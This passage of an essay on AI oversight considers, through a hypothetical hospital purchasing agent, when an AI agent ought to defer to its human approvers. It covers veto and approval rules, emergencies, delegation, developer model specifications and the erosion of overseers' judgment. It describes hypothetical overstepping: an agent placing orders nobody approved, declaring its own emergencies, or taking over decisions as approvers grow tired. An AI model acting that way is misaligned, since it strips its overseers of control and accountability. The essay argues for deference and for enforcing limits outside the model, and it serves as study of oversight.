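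A consequentialist, who judges rules and actions by their results, can accept all of this and say that the calculation was incomplete because it left out overconfidence, unclear responsibility and people's wish to run their own lives. A strict rule of deference is then justified as long as it leads to better results than letting the agent judge each case. But if the agent's 95% confidence is accurate, asking Ben loses 1.1 per order compared with acting alone, and patients may bear some of that loss.

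This reply is persuasive about which rule the hospital should have, but it doesn't entitle the agent to make its own exceptions. The hospital can compare a few hundred of the agent's proposals with what happened, and then let it place some kinds of order alone or replace Ben as an approver. Everyone can see such a change, the hospital can reverse it, and it doesn't depend on the agent's opinion of itself. Until then, the agent can tell Ben why it disagrees, ask him to look again, or report to the hospital that approvals are going wrong.

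An agent can defer to people without carrying out every instruction immediately. If Ben approves 400 beds for a ward with room for 40, the agent can hold the order and ask him or Ana to confirm it. A person still makes the decision, whereas the agent would be making it if it ordered beds that nobody had approved.

### Silence, incapacity and emergency

In the off-switch game the person always responds, but Ana may never see the message. A veto rule lets the agent go ahead unless she objects in time, while an approval rule makes it wait until she agrees. If she has a 40% chance of answering within the hour, the veto rule is worth 5.4 in the example above and the approval rule 3.0. But if only 60% of such orders were sound, the veto rule would be worth 0.9 and the approval rule 2.1. The better rule depends on how good the agent's proposals are, so the agent shouldn't choose between them.

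The assistants in Electric Elves could act after a time-out because the group had authorized them to make those decisions. The purchasing agent can't approve a large order itself, so it has to keep looking for someone who can, such as Ben or a manager on call.

Incapacity is a harder case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool to offer the child a big red off switch. They add that this clearly doesn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the issue is the capacity to reason.

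The model represents the toddler as someone with a very high error rate, but a hospital should not define incapacity that way. The acceptable error rate falls as the agent becomes more confident, so Ana would also fail the test if the agent were 99% confident. Ana also differs from the toddler because the child never had authority over the trip, and the car can defer to the parents.

An adult with authority can temporarily lose the capacity to use it, for example during a high fever. If Ben's approvals stop making sense, the agent can hold the orders and alert a colleague. A person should then judge whether Ben is fit to decide. If he isn't, the decision passes to Ana, not the agent. Similarly, a car whose driver doesn't respond to a takeover request stops instead of finishing the journey.

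The rule is hardest to defend in an emergency. Suppose a ward runs out of a clotting drug at two in the morning, the order is above the limit, and neither approver answers. If a patient could die, it is hard to justify waiting for the sake of accountability. But an agent that decides for itself what counts as an emergency will often be wrong when it declares one. Suppose one in a hundred large orders at night is a real emergency, and the agent recognises 95% of the real ones but raises a false alarm for 5% of the others. Only about 16% of its alarms would be real.

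The hospital can prepare for this by letting the nurse on duty declare an emergency, which allows the agent to order drugs from a fixed list up to a fixed sum. Without such a rule, the agent can still phone the doctor on call, find out which other wards have the drug and prepare the order so that someone can approve it with one reply. Someone in a hospital is nearly always awake and able to act. If nobody were, the case for ordering the drug would be strong, though an agent that makes exceptions for cases like this may also make them for cases that only look similar.

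People can also settle a question in advance. Before she goes on leave, Ana might write, "If I haven't answered by noon, order the usual brand." The agent can then treat her silence at noon as approval for that order. A delegation like this should have a spending limit and an end date, and Ana must be able to withdraw it. Ben can't delegate his approval of large orders to the agent this way, because the hospital wanted a person to look at them.

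Suppose Ben tells the agent on Monday not to accept his approvals after five, because he gets careless. On Thursday at half past five he approves an order and insists that it go through. If the restriction was only his own request, he can withdraw it, though the agent could remind him of it and suggest that Ana check the order. If the restriction is a hospital rule, the order has to wait until Ana approves it or Ben does so the next morning.

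### What developers tell their models

The hospital's agent probably runs on a model from a large developer, and several developers have published documents on how their models should behave. Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents, a model's deference to a person doesn't depend on how often that person is right.

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, the Anthropic document quoted earlier on manipulation, write that accepting oversight "does not mean blind obedience". They ask Claude not to work against authorised people who keep AI in check. If those people tell it to stop, for instance, it should do so "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning". Their main reason is that training is imperfect, so a model may have harmful values or mistaken views. This reason resembles the objection that the agent supplies its own numbers, and it could lose force as training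 improves. They accordingly limit the priority on accepting oversight to the current period of AI development.

The constitution also covers ordinary disagreements. Users have a right to decide matters "within their own life and purview", and the businesses that deploy Claude can make reasonable product decisions without justifying them. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to do it the user's way. The hospital's approval rule seems closer to these cases than to the oversight of AI, but both parts of the document give reasons to respect it.

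OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, revised in October 2026, which sets out a chain of command. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those, and users direct the model's work within both. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says that models should follow the chain "even when some people might disagree with the result in a particular case". One reason OpenAI gives is its respect for human autonomy and intellectual freedom. Unlike Anthropic's reason, this one would still hold if models became more reliable than the people they work for.

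Under the October version, models should use judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight", according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) describes a new principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them. The revision also adds guidance on using memories to understand what people intend. Under that guidance, the purchasing agent could use Ben's past messages to work out which order he means by "no", but using them to discount the "no" would be very different. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

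Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is a draft for the company's own models. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that the draft bans certain actions and that Microsoft is seeking feedback on it. According to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, it aims to keep people in meaningful control. That aim suggests that a model should let an order lapse if nobody has approved it.

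These documents describe what developers want, and models may not comply. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec. The Microsoft draft is meant to guide development from 2027. So the hospital should also enforce its rule outside the model, for example by having the ordering system reject large orders that lack an approval.

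### When agents wear down the people who check them

Ben's right to decide is worth less if working with the agent makes him worse at deciding. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise, and the less prepared they are to step in when it fails.

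Mitchell and colleagues add that rewarding approvals in training can create a feedback loop. When tired approvers say yes quickly, training favours summaries that are easy to skim, which make the next approval quicker and less careful.

This is a serious problem for any agent that uses error rates to decide whether to defer. If it sent Ben so many requests that his error rate rose from 20% to 35%, asking him in the first example would be worth 3.8, less than the 4 from acting alone. The agent would take over decisions because of a decline it had helped cause, and Ben would get even less practice.

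The size of the effect is still unclear. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws on studies of older automation and of AI-assisted writing and programming, and on people's accounts of their own work. They describe some of this evidence as initial, and they did not follow approvers over months to see whether their decisions got worse. The mechanism is plausible, but a hospital can't use the paper to predict whether Ben's judgment would decline, or how quickly.

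One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise steps in a plan already under way. That makes the job harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn it. They have a stronger answer to the claim that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. If developers align models using approval from tired people, the models learn from poor judgments.

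Some of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues suggest would be easy to try. Ben could write down his own view of an order before he sees the agent's recommendation. The agent could group related orders into one review and leave him only the decisions that need human judgment. But fewer decisions mean less practice, so he should regularly handle some orders without the agent. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tests like the fake orders described earlier. A missed error would lead to a break, a change of duties or retraining. They warn that the results could end up in performance evaluations.

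This takes time that the hospital hoped to save. If it won't give Ben that time, it should openly let the agent place these orders and name a manager who answers for the results. Otherwise Ben will take the blame for orders he had no real chance to check.
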